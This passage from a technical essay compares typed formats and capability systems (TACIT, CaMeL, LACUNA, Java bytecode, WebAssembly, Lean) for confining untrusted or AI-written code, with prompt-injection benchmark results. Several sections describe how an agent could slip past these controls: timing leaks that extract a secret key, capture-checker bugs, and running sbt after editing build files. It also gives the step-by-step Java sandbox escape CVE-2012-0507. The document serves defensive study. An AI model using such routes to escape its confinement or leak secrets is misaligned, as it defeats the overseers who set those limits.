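The test provides little evidence about an author who looks for holes in the type checker. The injections were written to persuade a model to reveal secrets, and the most advanced ones supplied Scala code that simply read the secret files. An expert attacker would instead look for a compiler bug or a careless library function.

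According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's documentation, users should turn off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the network, because an agent can use them to bypass the type checker. In an early version of the documentation, TACIT did not yet use the compiler's safe mode and instead searched the agent's code for forbidden text patterns. For example, anyone who added a database function to TACIT was supposed to add patterns that blocked direct use of Java's database library. Such a list has the same weakness as Safe Haskell's list of forbidden extensions.

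### AgentDojo and the comparison with CaMeL

AgentDojo is a standard set of prompt-injection tests in which an agent handles a user's bank account, office documents, Slack messages or travel bookings. Odersky and colleagues used it to compare TACIT with CaMeL, an earlier defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025.

CaMeL also has the model write a program, but it tracks data instead of code. The program is written in a subset of Python, and CaMeL's own interpreter labels each value with its origin and checks the labels before each action. The agent can't define its own functions in this subset, because tracking data through them is much harder. TACIT allows them, since each function's type lists the capabilities it can use.

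The table gives the share of user tasks completed and, in brackets, the number of successful attacks:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% (0) | 56.9% (0) | 62.5% (1) | 59.0% (0) |
| Workspace | 53.8% (0) | 50.5% (0) | 81.4% (0) | 52.9% (0) |
| Slack | 48.6% (0) | 40.0% (0) | 68.6% (0) | 47.6% (0) |
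| Travel | 1.4% (0) | 64.3% (0) | 74.3% (0) | 68.6% (1) |

Both systems stopped almost all of the 963 attacks attempted against each model. TACIT's one failure is arguably not a failure. An attacker had planted an advertisement for another hotel in a hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

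Odersky and colleagues describe the task scores of TACIT and CaMeL as comparable, but TACIT did worse in six of the eight comparisons. With o4-mini-high, its completion rate was 28.5 percentage points lower on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. One likely reason is that the agent has to plan without seeing the emails or messages it is working on. TACIT's large lead on travel tasks with Gemini probably reflects a specific problem with CaMeL on that model, because CaMeL completed 74.3% of the same tasks with o4-mini-high.

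The rule that `map` accepts only pure functions may have done little to block these attacks. In the AgentDojo version, the functions for sending money and email list no capabilities in their types, and the agent's instructions discuss side effects inside `map`. The attacks probably failed because emails, files and reviews arrived as classified data, so the agent that chose the actions never read the planted instructions.

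### How well models write the Scala

Scala's capture checking is experimental, so models have seen few examples of it. To find out whether this makes agents less capable, Odersky and colleagues used τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. They compared ordinary tool calls with Scala code over ten runs per task. The last two columns give the share of Scala snippets that needed at least one retry:

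| Model | Airline: tools → Scala | Retail: tools → Scala | Retries, airline | Retries, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | 1.58% | 0.32% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 1.43% | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | 7.93% | 1.57% |

Every score rose slightly. Failed snippets needed between 1.06 and 1.39 retries on average, and the compiler checked a typical snippet in under a second. Common mistakes had little to do with capabilities. For example, models wrote one dollar sign in interpolated strings, where Scala requires two to print one.

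These retry rates are far below the 24% compile failure rate of GPT-5's Haskell programs in the tests by Lang and colleagues, but the tasks are very different. A τ²-bench snippet may only look up an order and cancel it. The functions the agent calls, such as `cancelReservation`, have ordinary types with no capture sets. The results therefore show that models can write simple typed Scala, but not that they can handle complicated capture sets.

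SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, is a harder test because the agent has to request access to files and commands. MiniMax M2.5 fixed 43.3% of the bugs with its usual tools and 41.7% through TACIT, a difference of five bugs.

### LACUNA: filling a gap in a running program

In TACIT, each snippet is a separate request from the agent. Several of the same researchers went further in a system published in May 2026. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a program call a model at any point where it needs a value:

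```
val primes: List[Int] = agent("keep only the primes in xs")
```

When the program reaches this line, LACUNA sends the model the request, the surrounding code, the variables in scope and the required result type. The model replies with Scala code. The compiler checks it as if a programmer had written it on that line, so the code can use `xs` and must produce a `List[Int]`. If the code fails the check, the model gets the error messages and tries again. The model's code can also call `agent` to divide a large task into smaller ones.

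The compiler accepts or rejects each reply as a whole. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an account that holds 100. The program asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as an `Int`, and the model writes:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line produces a string, so the compiler rejects the reply. The first line never runs, and the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. If the language checked types only at run time, the first line would already have subtracted the 50. If the program then detected the wrong result and retried, a correct second reply would leave a balance of 0 instead of 50.

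This protection covers only errors the compiler can find. If a reply compiles but fails halfway through, for example because a network connection drops, its earlier actions have already happened.

LACUNA can also use the `Classified` wrapper, and makes it more flexible. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function it passes to `map` without seeing the secret. In LACUNA, that function can call a trusted local model, which reads the secret and writes code to suit it. The compiler then checks that this code is also pure.

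### LACUNA's results

Models had much more trouble with LACUNA than with TACIT:

| Test | Model | Replies rejected by the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, research questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.4% |
| τ²-bench, retail | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.2% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 27.1% of 830 questions correctly and needed 0.7 retries per question on average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that type checking did not reduce accuracy, but they did not run the same models on these questions without it.

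The LACUNA paper compares LACUNA with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench. Over 392 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. On retail tasks alone, the scores were 58.8% and 80.9%. The paper's abstract describes the overall result as "on par" with tool calls, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls.

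TACIT's agents wrote Scala for the same retail tasks with retry rates below 2%, so the language alone cannot explain LACUNA's difficulties. In LACUNA, the model must also handle the conversation, earlier results and the shop's rules in code. Zhao and colleagues ran each task only once and used small, cheap models with reasoning turned off, so stronger models should do better.

On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight comparisons but let through eight of about 1,900 attempted attacks. Zhao and colleagues explain that capabilities limit which actions an agent can take but cannot stop an attacker from persuading it to misuse an action its task requires. For example, an agent that must send an email could be persuaded to send the wrong one.

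### Known limits

Neither system promises functional correctness. An agent can book the wrong flight or miscalculate a refund in perfectly typed code.

The guarantee against leaks does not cover timing. This function is pure, so `map` accepts it:

```
key.map(k => if k.startsWith("A") then slowSum() else 0)
```

If `slowSum` is a long calculation and the agent can time the snippet, it learns whether the key starts with A. Odersky and colleagues mention that this kind of leak can reveal a single bit, but an agent could repeat it with other letters until it had the whole key.

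Capture checking also covers only Scala code. An agent can ask to run ordinary programs by name, and the compiler can't control what they do. For example, `cat` could return a secret file as plain text. TACIT has an optional strict mode that blocks such file commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, but one of their examples is `sbt`, a build tool that runs Scala code from the project's build files. An agent that could edit those files and then run `sbt` could execute code that never went through safe mode. They also recommend an operating-system sandbox as a second defence.

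The trusted base includes the whole Scala compiler, the runtime, the local model and the capability library, whose reusable part is about 1,000 lines long. The core of capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but there is still no proof that safe mode provides its stated guarantees.

### Holes in the capture checker

Bugs in capture checking are a practical concern. In *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a Scala user describes a function that takes one or more random-number generators and returns one at random. Its declared capture set included only the first generator, yet the compiler accepted it. Odersky replied that the compiler would even have accepted a type describing the result as pure. In principle, an agent could have used such a bug to pass `Classified.map` a function that writes to the network. The bug was still present in a test release of Scala 3.8, but a development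 build from late December 2025 rejected the code.

A similar problem turned up after TACIT's release. In April 2026, *Fix secondary constructor capture checking* (odersky, 2026) reported that the compiler failed to track capabilities when a program created an object through one of its class's secondary constructors, so the object could hold a capability that did not appear in its type. *Capture checking and lateral escape of Labels* describes a milder gap, in which the compiler accepts code where an error handler silently cancels an early exit from a block.

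These are bugs in the checker, not reported attacks on TACIT. Ordinary users and developers found them without trying to break into anything, so a determined attacker would probably find more. Such bugs could soon matter outside research, because Odersky's university, EPFL, and the company VirtusLab are building a production-grade agent called CapybaraClaw on top of TACIT, according to the Scala Days talk abstract *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*.

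### Could Haskell do the same?

Odersky and colleagues consider Haskell as an alternative foundation. They note that Haskell already separates pure functions from effects but has no built-in capabilities like those Scala tracks. A programmer would have to represent each resource in the type system, probably with linear types or a more elaborate version of `IO`.

The `Classified` wrapper is the easy part. In Haskell it takes only a few lines:

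```
newtype Classified a = MkClassified a     -- constructor kept private

mapClassified :: (a -> b) -> Classified a -> Classified b
mapClassified f (MkClassified x) = MkClassified (f x)
```

Safe Haskell ensures that a function of type `a -> b` has no side effects. If `f` returns an `IO` action that would upload the secret, the result is a `Classified (IO ())`. The agent cannot take the action out of the wrapper and run it.

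Temporary access to a resource is harder, but System F's polymorphism can express it:

```
withFiles :: (∀s. Files s -> FileIO s a) -> RIO a
```

Here `s` is a label for one period of access. The block must work for every possible `s`, so its result type `a` cannot mention `s`, which prevents the block from returning an action that still uses the files. Haskell's standard library uses this technique for temporary mutable variables. The technique becomes awkward when code needs several resources at once, whereas a Scala capture set can list them.

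A recipient who wants only to keep secrets from an agent could therefore build much of TACIT in Haskell. The agent would have to deliver Haskell source rather than Core, because in Core it could open the `Classified` wrapper with the same kind of cast used to escape from `RIO`.

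## Java bytecode and WebAssembly: typed formats made for untrusted code

Core offers little protection against hostile authors because GHC's developers designed it for code that GHC itself produces. Compilers also produce Java bytecode and WebAssembly, but their designers expected programs to arrive from strangers over the internet, so the software that runs these programs checks them first.

### How the Java verifier tracks types

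A Java compiler turns each class into a file of bytecode, instructions for an imaginary processor called the Java Virtual Machine (JVM). Oracle's *The class File Format* explains that a browser cannot tell whether a file it downloaded came from a trustworthy compiler or an attacker. A file from a trustworthy compiler may also be out of date if another class it relies on has since changed. The JVM therefore verifies each class file before running it.

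A method keeps its variables in numbered slots and does its calculations on a stack. The verifier goes through the instructions without running them and tracks only the type of each slot and stack entry. Take a method that returns the absolute value of an integer:

```
static int abs(int x) { if (x >= 0) return x; return -x; }

     Instruction    Slot 0    Stack before the instruction
0    iload_0        int       empty
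1    iflt 6         int       int
4    iload_0        int       empty
5    ireturn        int       int
     frame for 6:   int       empty
6    iload_0        int       empty
7    ineg           int       int
8    ireturn        int       int
```

`iload_0` copies the int in slot 0 onto the stack, so the verifier requires an int in that slot and adds an int to its record of the stack. `iflt 6` removes an int from the stack and jumps to instruction 6 if the int is negative. `ineg` replaces an int with its negative, and `ireturn` requires an int on the stack and a method declared to return one.

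The line before instruction 6 is a stack map frame. The compiler stores these frames in the class file, and each one gives the types that the slots and stack must have at a place where jumps can land. When the verifier reaches `iflt 6`, it compares its current record with the frame for 6 and finds that they match, so the jump is safe. Execution never continues past `ireturn`, so the verifier resumes at instruction 6 with the types in the frame. According to Oracle, the verifier rejects any code that follows an unconditional jump or return but has no frame.

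Without frames, the verifier would have to combine the types from every jump that leads to instruction 6, and for loops it would have to repeat this until the types stopped changing. JVMs still do this for class files from before Java 6 (2006). Frames simplify checking in the same way as Core's type annotations, and an attacker gains nothing by falsifying them. If the frame for instruction 6 listed an int on the stack, the jump from `iflt` would no longer match it and the verifier would reject the method.

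These checks stop an attacker from choosing a number and using it as the address of an object. They also stop code from using a new object before its constructor has run. The verifier is less strict about interfaces, which list methods an implementing class must provide. It accepts any object where an interface is required, and the JVM checks at run time that the object has the method being called.

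Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, found gaps in the early specification that could lead developers to build insecure verifiers. The current specification gives the verification rules as a program in the logic language Prolog.

### The applet sandbox

Verification gives type and memory safety but not confinement. Java's designers added confinement with the Security Manager, which controlled at run time what code could access. It mainly restricted applets, small programs that web pages ran inside the browser. An applet could not read local files without the user's permission and could connect only to the server it came from (Race 2025, *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets*).

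Type confusion, in which a program treats an object of one type as another, could break this sandbox. A well-known case is CVE-2012-0507, a flaw in the standard library class AtomicReferenceArray. This class holds an array of objects and wrote to it with an unchecked memory operation. An attack worked as follows:

1. The applet loaded a specially prepared AtomicReferenceArray whose internal array was also available to the applet as an array of the attacker's own class.
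2. It used AtomicReferenceArray to store its class loader, the object that brings new code into the JVM, in that array.
3. It read the same object back as a member of the attacker's class, which gave it access to methods that applets could not normally call.
4. It used those methods to load a new class with full permissions.

The applet's bytecode could pass the verifier because each instruction had the right types. The error was in a trusted library that used an unsafe operation, much like a bug in a Safe Haskell module marked Trustworthy. In 2012, the Flashback malware used this flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of Macs.

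Java's developers have since retired the sandbox. They disabled the Security Manager permanently in JDK 24, released in March 2025, and removed the programming interface for applets from JDK 26 a year later. Browsers had already stopped running applets. Mullan (2021), in *JEP 411*, and Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, give further reasons:

- **Maintenance.** Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code, so checking permissions was manageable. By the end, more than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own. Even asking for the local time required extra permission, because the library had to read a time-zone file.
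- **Difficulty.** A developer who wanted to restrict a program to reading one folder also had to list every other permission it needed. Most of the few applications that turned the Security Manager on simply granted everything.
- **Limited benefit.** The Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. Many attacks now use malicious data instead of malicious code.

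Mullan and Buckley recommend sandboxing Java programs from outside, with containers, virtual machines or the operating system. Critics of Safe Haskell gave similar advice. Java still uses the bytecode verifier, because type safety does not depend on the Security Manager.

### Validating a WebAssembly sequence

WebAssembly is a newer format that browsers and servers use to run code compiled from many languages. W3C's *Introduction* (2026), part of the WebAssembly 3.0 standard, calls the checking stage validation. Like the JVM, WebAssembly calculates on a stack, and each instruction has a type that lists the kinds of values it removes from the stack and the kinds it adds. For example, `i32.add` has type [i32 i32] → [i32] because it removes two 32-bit integers and puts their sum on the stack.

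WebAssembly's *Instructions* gives the rule for adding an instruction to a sequence. Leaving out subtyping, with each letter standing for a list of types, it is:

```
if    the sequence so far has type   [a] → [b c]
and   the next instruction has type  [c] → [d]
then  the longer sequence has type   [a] → [b d]
```

The next instruction uses the top of the stack, c, and leaves everything below it, b, alone. Here is the rule applied to code that takes an address from a variable, adds 4 and reads the integer stored there:

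```
Instruction      Its type              The sequence so far
local.get 0      [] → [i32]            [] → [i32]
i32.const 4      [] → [i32]            [] → [i32 i32]
i32.add          [i32 i32] → [i32]     [] → [i32]
i32.load         [i32] → [i32]         [] → [i32]
```

At the second line, c is empty and b is the i32 already on the stack, so the stack grows to two integers. At the third line, c is both integers, and their sum replaces them. If the second line were `f32.const 4`, which pushes a floating-point number, the rule would not apply to `i32.add` and validation would fail.

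WebAssembly does not need Java's stack map frames because code cannot jump to an arbitrary instruction. Programs consist of nested blocks and loops with declared types, and a jump can only leave an enclosing block or restart an enclosing loop. The validator keeps a list of the enclosing blocks and loops and compares the stack with the declared type at each jump. It can check a module in one pass while the module downloads.

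### The soundness proof

In 2018, Conrad Watt published a machine-checked proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, that WebAssembly's type system is sound. *CT-Wasm* (2018) puts Watt's model at about 8,600 lines. The proof establishes progress and preservation, but allows a valid program to trap, or stop with an error. Reading outside the module's memory causes a trap, which is a defined outcome rather than a stuck state.

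*CT-Wasm* extends WebAssembly with types for secret values and proves that well-typed code does not leak them through its timing. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper does not protect against timing leaks.

Watt's 2018 proof does not cover features that the standard added later, such as garbage-collected objects. However, *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018) notes that WebAssembly's working group requires a formal specification for every addition. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) describes a tool that generates the written specification from a single machine-readable source and is also meant to generate definitions for proof assistants.

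The proof is about the language, so the software that runs WebAssembly can still have bugs. Developers can look for them by comparing the software's results with those of WasmRef-Isabelle, a verified interpreter listed in the survey *WebAssembly and Security* (2024).

### What validation leaves to the host

The instruction `i32.load` accepts any integer as an address, so validation cannot guarantee that the address is safe. WebAssembly divides the work of confinement between three mechanisms:

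| Mechanism | When it acts | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Before the program runs | Type errors and jumps to arbitrary code |
| Bounds checks | At each memory access | Access to memory outside the module's own |
| Imports | When the host loads the module | Any use of files, the network or other resources that the host has not provided |

A WebAssembly module has no built-in way to open a file or send a message. It can only call outside functions that it imports, and the host decides which ones to supply. An approved list of functions restricts a Haskell plug-in in the same way, but WebAssembly has this restriction by default. The host's developers still have to write the supplied functions carefully. W3C also warns that modules may be able to obtain secrets through hardware side effects such as timing.

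Bounds checks protect the host from the module, but they do not protect the module from itself. Suppose a C program stores a user's name next to a flag that records whether the user is an administrator:

```
struct { char name[8]; int is_admin; } user;
strcpy(user.name, input);
```

The function `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits. If `input` has nine characters, `strcpy` writes the ninth into `is_admin` and makes it nonzero, which C treats as true. In WebAssembly, `user` is a few bytes within one large block of memory. The byte just past the end of `name` is still inside that block, so the write doesn't trap.

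WebAssembly keeps return addresses out of the module's memory, so an attacker cannot use such an overflow to overwrite them, as they could in an ordinary C program. But C function pointers become numbers stored in that memory, and changing one can make the program call a different function of the same type. If the module imports a function that sends email, an attacker who corrupts the module's data may be able to send email.

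WebAssembly's newer garbage-collected objects avoid this problem. Code reads a field with `struct.get`, which takes a typed reference and a fixed field number, so it cannot miscalculate an address (WebAssembly *Instructions*, later version). C programs cannot easily use these objects because C relies on raw addresses. In *RichWasm*, Paraskevopoulou, Fitzgibbons and colleagues (2024) propose a more detailed type system that lets modules in different languages share memory safely. Their soundness proof takes 52,000 lines, plus 14,000 lines of definitions and theorem statements.

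### Typed assembly and proof-carrying code

Research in the late 1990s applied the same approach to real machine code. Morrisett and colleagues developed typed assembly language for Intel processors as TALx86. Each jump target has a type that lists what every register must contain. The checker compares these types at each jump, as the Java verifier does with stack map frames.

Necula's proof-carrying code replaces the types with a logical proof, which the producer supplies and the recipient checks. The proof can cover any property that the recipient can state in logic, including functional correctness as well as type safety. Java's stack map frames are a simple example of evidence supplied with the code, since they save the recipient from inferring the types.

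### Aver's certified modules

Aver applies proof-carrying code to WebAssembly written with AI. Its documentation describes it as a typed language "designed for AI to write in and humans to review". Ted Neward's research site lists jasisz as Aver's primary author. A function's type lists the effects it may have, so a function that fetches a web page must declare `Http.get`. A separate policy file can limit which sites the function contacts.

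The compiler can produce a WebAssembly module with a certificate that describes what its exported functions compute. The certificate contains a proof for Lean's small kernel to check. According to Aver's documentation for the verifier, a separate program called aver-cert checks the certificate as follows:

1. It reads the module and generates a Lean definition of its exact bytes, so a certificate for one module cannot pass for another.
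2. It adds its own copies of the trusted theorems and build files, so the producer cannot change them.
3. Lean checks the proof, and aver-cert confirms that it uses only approved axioms.
4. A second tool checks the finished proof again from scratch.

This follows the principle of Appel and colleagues that the recipient fixes the axioms and the theorem. The recipient does not have to trust the Aver compiler. aver-cert also runs an ordinary WebAssembly validator, because its Lean code does not check all the module's types. By default, aver-cert stops any Lean step that takes more than 15 minutes.

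The compiler and verifier are available, and the documentation includes a small module to certify. A module passes if at least one of its exported functions has a certificate, so the recipient must check which functions the certificate covers. There is less evidence for the broader aim that models will write Aver well and people will be able to trust the result without reading all the code. Aver's developer has published a benchmark of 108 code changes reviewed by AI, but it measures how easy Aver is to read, not how well models write it.

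Aver also depends on correct specifications. Its documentation has a function, `charge`, that takes an amount of money and rejects only zero. One of the listed tests confirms that charging −1 succeeds. A real payment system should probably reject a negative charge, but the code matches its specification.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* also uses Lean certificates with AI, but to verify the ordinary computations around a language model, not the model itself.

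A model could write WebAssembly directly, much as IRIS-14B learned to write LLVM IR. But compilers for many languages already produce WebAssembly, so the argument for writing Haskell instead of Core also applies to writing one of those languages instead of WebAssembly.

### Comparison with Core

| | Core | Java bytecode | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Changes with GHC | Published and versioned | Published W3C standard |
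| Checker | Core Lint, tied to the rest of GHC | Verifier built into the JVM | Single-pass validator |
| Private data | Lint does not protect it | JVM enforces access rules | Modules share only what they export |
| Time limit | None | None | None, but hosts can add one |

Java 26 accepts class files in every version of the format since 1996, according to Oracle's *Introduction*, whereas External Core stopped working when GHC's developers changed Core. Java's rules still change, however. For example, Oracle (2026) describes revisions to the verifier for a preview feature that makes programs set certain fields before using them.

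The WebAssembly standard sketches its validation algorithm in a few hundred lines of pseudo-code, though a full validator must handle many more instructions. The Java verifier is more complicated because it may have to load other classes to check whether one is a subclass of another. For both formats, the trusted base also includes the much larger software that runs the code.

The JVM checks access to private fields and methods when it links classes, so a Java version of the `SafeSql` wrapper could keep its constructor private even from an author who delivers bytecode. An author who delivers Core could call the constructor directly.

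WebAssembly protects a module's memory and functions unless the module exports them, and WebAssembly's *Type Soundness* presents this as a consequence of soundness. But WebAssembly compares the types of garbage-collected objects by their structure, so a module that receives such an object from another can declare a type with the same structure and read the fields. To keep a value private, the host can supply an opaque reference, which can serve as a capability. A module can store the reference and pass it back but cannot inspect or forge it.

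Both formats lose distinctions that Core keeps. In WebAssembly, an `Age` and an `Int` can both be plain i32 values. Neither format has System F's polymorphism, so the version of `login` that hides a password behind an unknown type would lose that protection.

**Resource limits.** None of the three checkers rejects an endless loop. This one is valid WebAssembly:

```
loop
  br 0
end
```

The instruction `br 0` jumps back to the start of the loop. A WebAssembly engine can stop the loop by adding a counter to the machine code it generates, as Wasmtime does with its "fuel" option. A host can also limit how much memory a module may use. GHC's runtime, by contrast, may be unable to interrupt a loop that allocates no memory.

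A recipient can combine Haskell's types with WebAssembly's confinement, because GHC has been able to compile to WebAssembly since version 9.6. If a bug in GHC let a hostile program convert any type to any other, the program could corrupt its own module's memory but not the host's. It could also bypass a Haskell wrapper such as `RIO`, because the wrapper would be in the same module. The recipient should therefore put the most important restrictions, such as which files the program may open, in the functions that the host supplies.

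## Lean: a small type checker that AI systems already write for

Aver's certificates become proofs that Lean's kernel checks. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, structured much like GHC. Its users write in a rich surface language, and an elaborator fills in what they left implicit, producing a term in a small typed language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small trusted component that must check every proof before it counts. By contrast, GHC runs Core Lint only if someone turns it on.

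### A proposition as a type

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. A proof of "p and q", written p ∧ q, is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of p → q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. This theorem states that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
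  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The lines after `by` are tactics, instructions for building the proof. The elaborator follows them and produces a term. In the notation used for Core, it is:

```
swap : ∀p. ∀q. p ∧ q → q ∧ p
swap = Λp. Λq. λ(h:p ∧ q).
         And.intro @q @p (And.right @p @q h) (And.left @p @q h)
```

The kernel checks this term the way Lint checks `pair`, from the inside outwards:

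```
And.right @p @q h    : q
And.left @p @q h     : p
And.intro @q @p      : q → p → q ∧ p
the whole body       : q ∧ p
```

If the two halves were in the other order, `And.intro` would receive a proof of p where it needs a proof of q, and the kernel would reject the term. The Haskell function that swaps the halves of a pair elaborates to almost the same term.

Lean's types can also mention values, which System F's cannot. The statement "for every number n, n + 0 = n" is the type of functions that take a number n and return a proof of the equation for that n. Types like this are called dependent types, and they can express nearly anything a mathematician or programmer might want to prove. The kernel sometimes has to calculate to check them. For example, it accepts a one-word proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because it works out both sides and gets the same number.

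Lean's type theory is so powerful that no algorithm can decide every question of equality that arises in it, as Mario Carneiro showed in 2019. The kernel therefore sometimes fails on a term that the theory would allow. These failures make some extra work for the term's author, but they don't lead the kernel to accept anything false.

### Why a Core term proves nothing

If types are propositions, a type with no values is a false one. Haskell can declare such a type, and the looping expression from earlier is a term of it:

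```
data Void                       -- no constructors, so no values

bogus : Void
bogus = let loop:Void = loop in loop
```

Lint accepts `bogus`, but read as logic, `bogus` proves a falsehood, and anything follows from a falsehood. The earlier function `convert`, of type ∀a. ∀b. a → b, would prove that every proposition implies every other. So an accepted Core term shows that the program fits its type, but it isn't evidence that a statement is true.

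Lean closes both routes. Its elaborator rejects `theorem bogus : False := bogus` because it can't show that the recursion ends. The kernel doesn't rely on that check, because a definition in its language can refer only to earlier definitions and can recurse only through operators that go through a data type one constructor at a time. Those operators also require an answer for every constructor, so the incomplete case expression behind `convert` can't be written. Where a case is impossible, the author has to prove it, which Core doesn't require.

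A Lean programmer can still write a function that might run forever by marking it `partial`. The kernel then treats the function as opaque, and Lean requires evidence that its result type has at least one value, which rules out False.

### What models have proved

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally. The results of November 2026 support this claim.

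On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas computed from an n × n grid of numbers that look almost the same, except that the permanent has no minus signs. The determinant needs relatively few additions and multiplications, but Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent needs more than any polynomial in n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Any power n^k equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial.

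Both proofs came with Lean versions. Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that Anthropic's has 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines, and that an internal Claude model found the result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof. OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Aaronson considers a formal proof like these a much higher standard of certainty than journals normally require.

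A day later OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the number of edges needed to travel between its two most distant corners. The conjecture was that the diameter is at most a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Kalai had run a public collaboration in 2010 to settle the question (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*). The same batch of papers included a proof of the sunflower conjecture, the subject of a later collaboration of his.

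Sophie Huiberts, who works on these problems, says in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. Her reaction is close to what a delivery format is meant to make possible. No one could confirm the result by building the shape and measuring it, because the smallest example is in a space of 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI's estimate that she passes on.

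The laboratories chose to publish these successes, so they can't be used to calculate a pass rate, but an earlier release gives a rough one. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model, with Lean proofs for some. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and that the release covered 372 of them, some only in special cases. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results in the release. Leech et al. very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

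### Surface Lean, not kernel terms

The models wrote surface Lean. Their releases consist of source files that import Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. A recipient has to compile these files to get kernel terms to check. This is the arrangement recommended earlier for Haskell.

Surface Lean saves a model a lot of writing. To prove that a < b implies a + 1 ≤ b for whole numbers, the model can write `by omega`, which calls a procedure for simple arithmetic. The procedure builds the kernel term, with all its type arguments and intermediate steps. If a bug makes the procedure build an invalid term, the kernel rejects it.

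The recipient does have to run the elaborator, and surface Lean can contain programs that run during compilation. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempt used a sandbox, since compiling the code could in theory delete files, and ran out of memory. The code later compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

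Checking the finished terms can be much quicker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of the newer kernels checks all of Mathlib, 2.5 million lines of source, in about 100 seconds. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, adds that the current method for using such external kernels doesn't scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

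### From theorems to programs

Lean checks a proof about a program like any other proof. The recipient writes a specification as a type, and the author supplies the program and a term of that type. Dafny, a language with built-in specifications, and Verus, a tool that adds them to Rust, work similarly but require less effort from the author. Both use an automatic solver for the proof, so the author mainly supplies hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop.

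Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in the three languages. For each task a model received the specification and had to write a program and whatever proof the checker needed. Off-the-shelf models had the following success rates:

| Language | Specifications in the benchmark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
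| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The tasks came from different collections, so the gaps between languages are only a rough guide. Adding an English description to the formal specification made little difference. On an easier task, where the Dafny program already exists and only the hints are missing, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

Those scores date from September 2025, and the Lean figure in particular is probably far out of date. Con-leche, the fast kernel mentioned above, is a better sign of what models can do now. Claude wrote it in Lean under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and proved that it accepts only consistent collections of definitions, in the sense that each collection has an interpretation in set theory. Con-leche is a useful program of realistic difficulty, and on Mathlib it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the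 official kernel, which has no such proof.

### A specification for sorting

The earlier function `sort xs = []` satisfied Haskell's type checker. It can also satisfy a specification. Here is a first attempt at one in Lean, for lists of numbers:

```
def Sorted : List Nat → Prop
  | []          => True
  | [_]         => True
  | a :: b :: t => a ≤ b ∧ Sorted (b :: t)

def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

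theorem sort_sorted (xs : List Nat) : Sorted (sort xs) := trivial
```

`Sorted` means that each number is no greater than the next. An empty list meets this condition, so the theorem is true and its proof takes one word, but the function is useless.

The specification needs a link between the result and the input, and several plausible links are too weak:

| What the specification requires of the result | A wrong program that satisfies it |
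|---|---|
| In order | Always return the empty list |
| In order, with the same length as the input | Replace every number with 0 |
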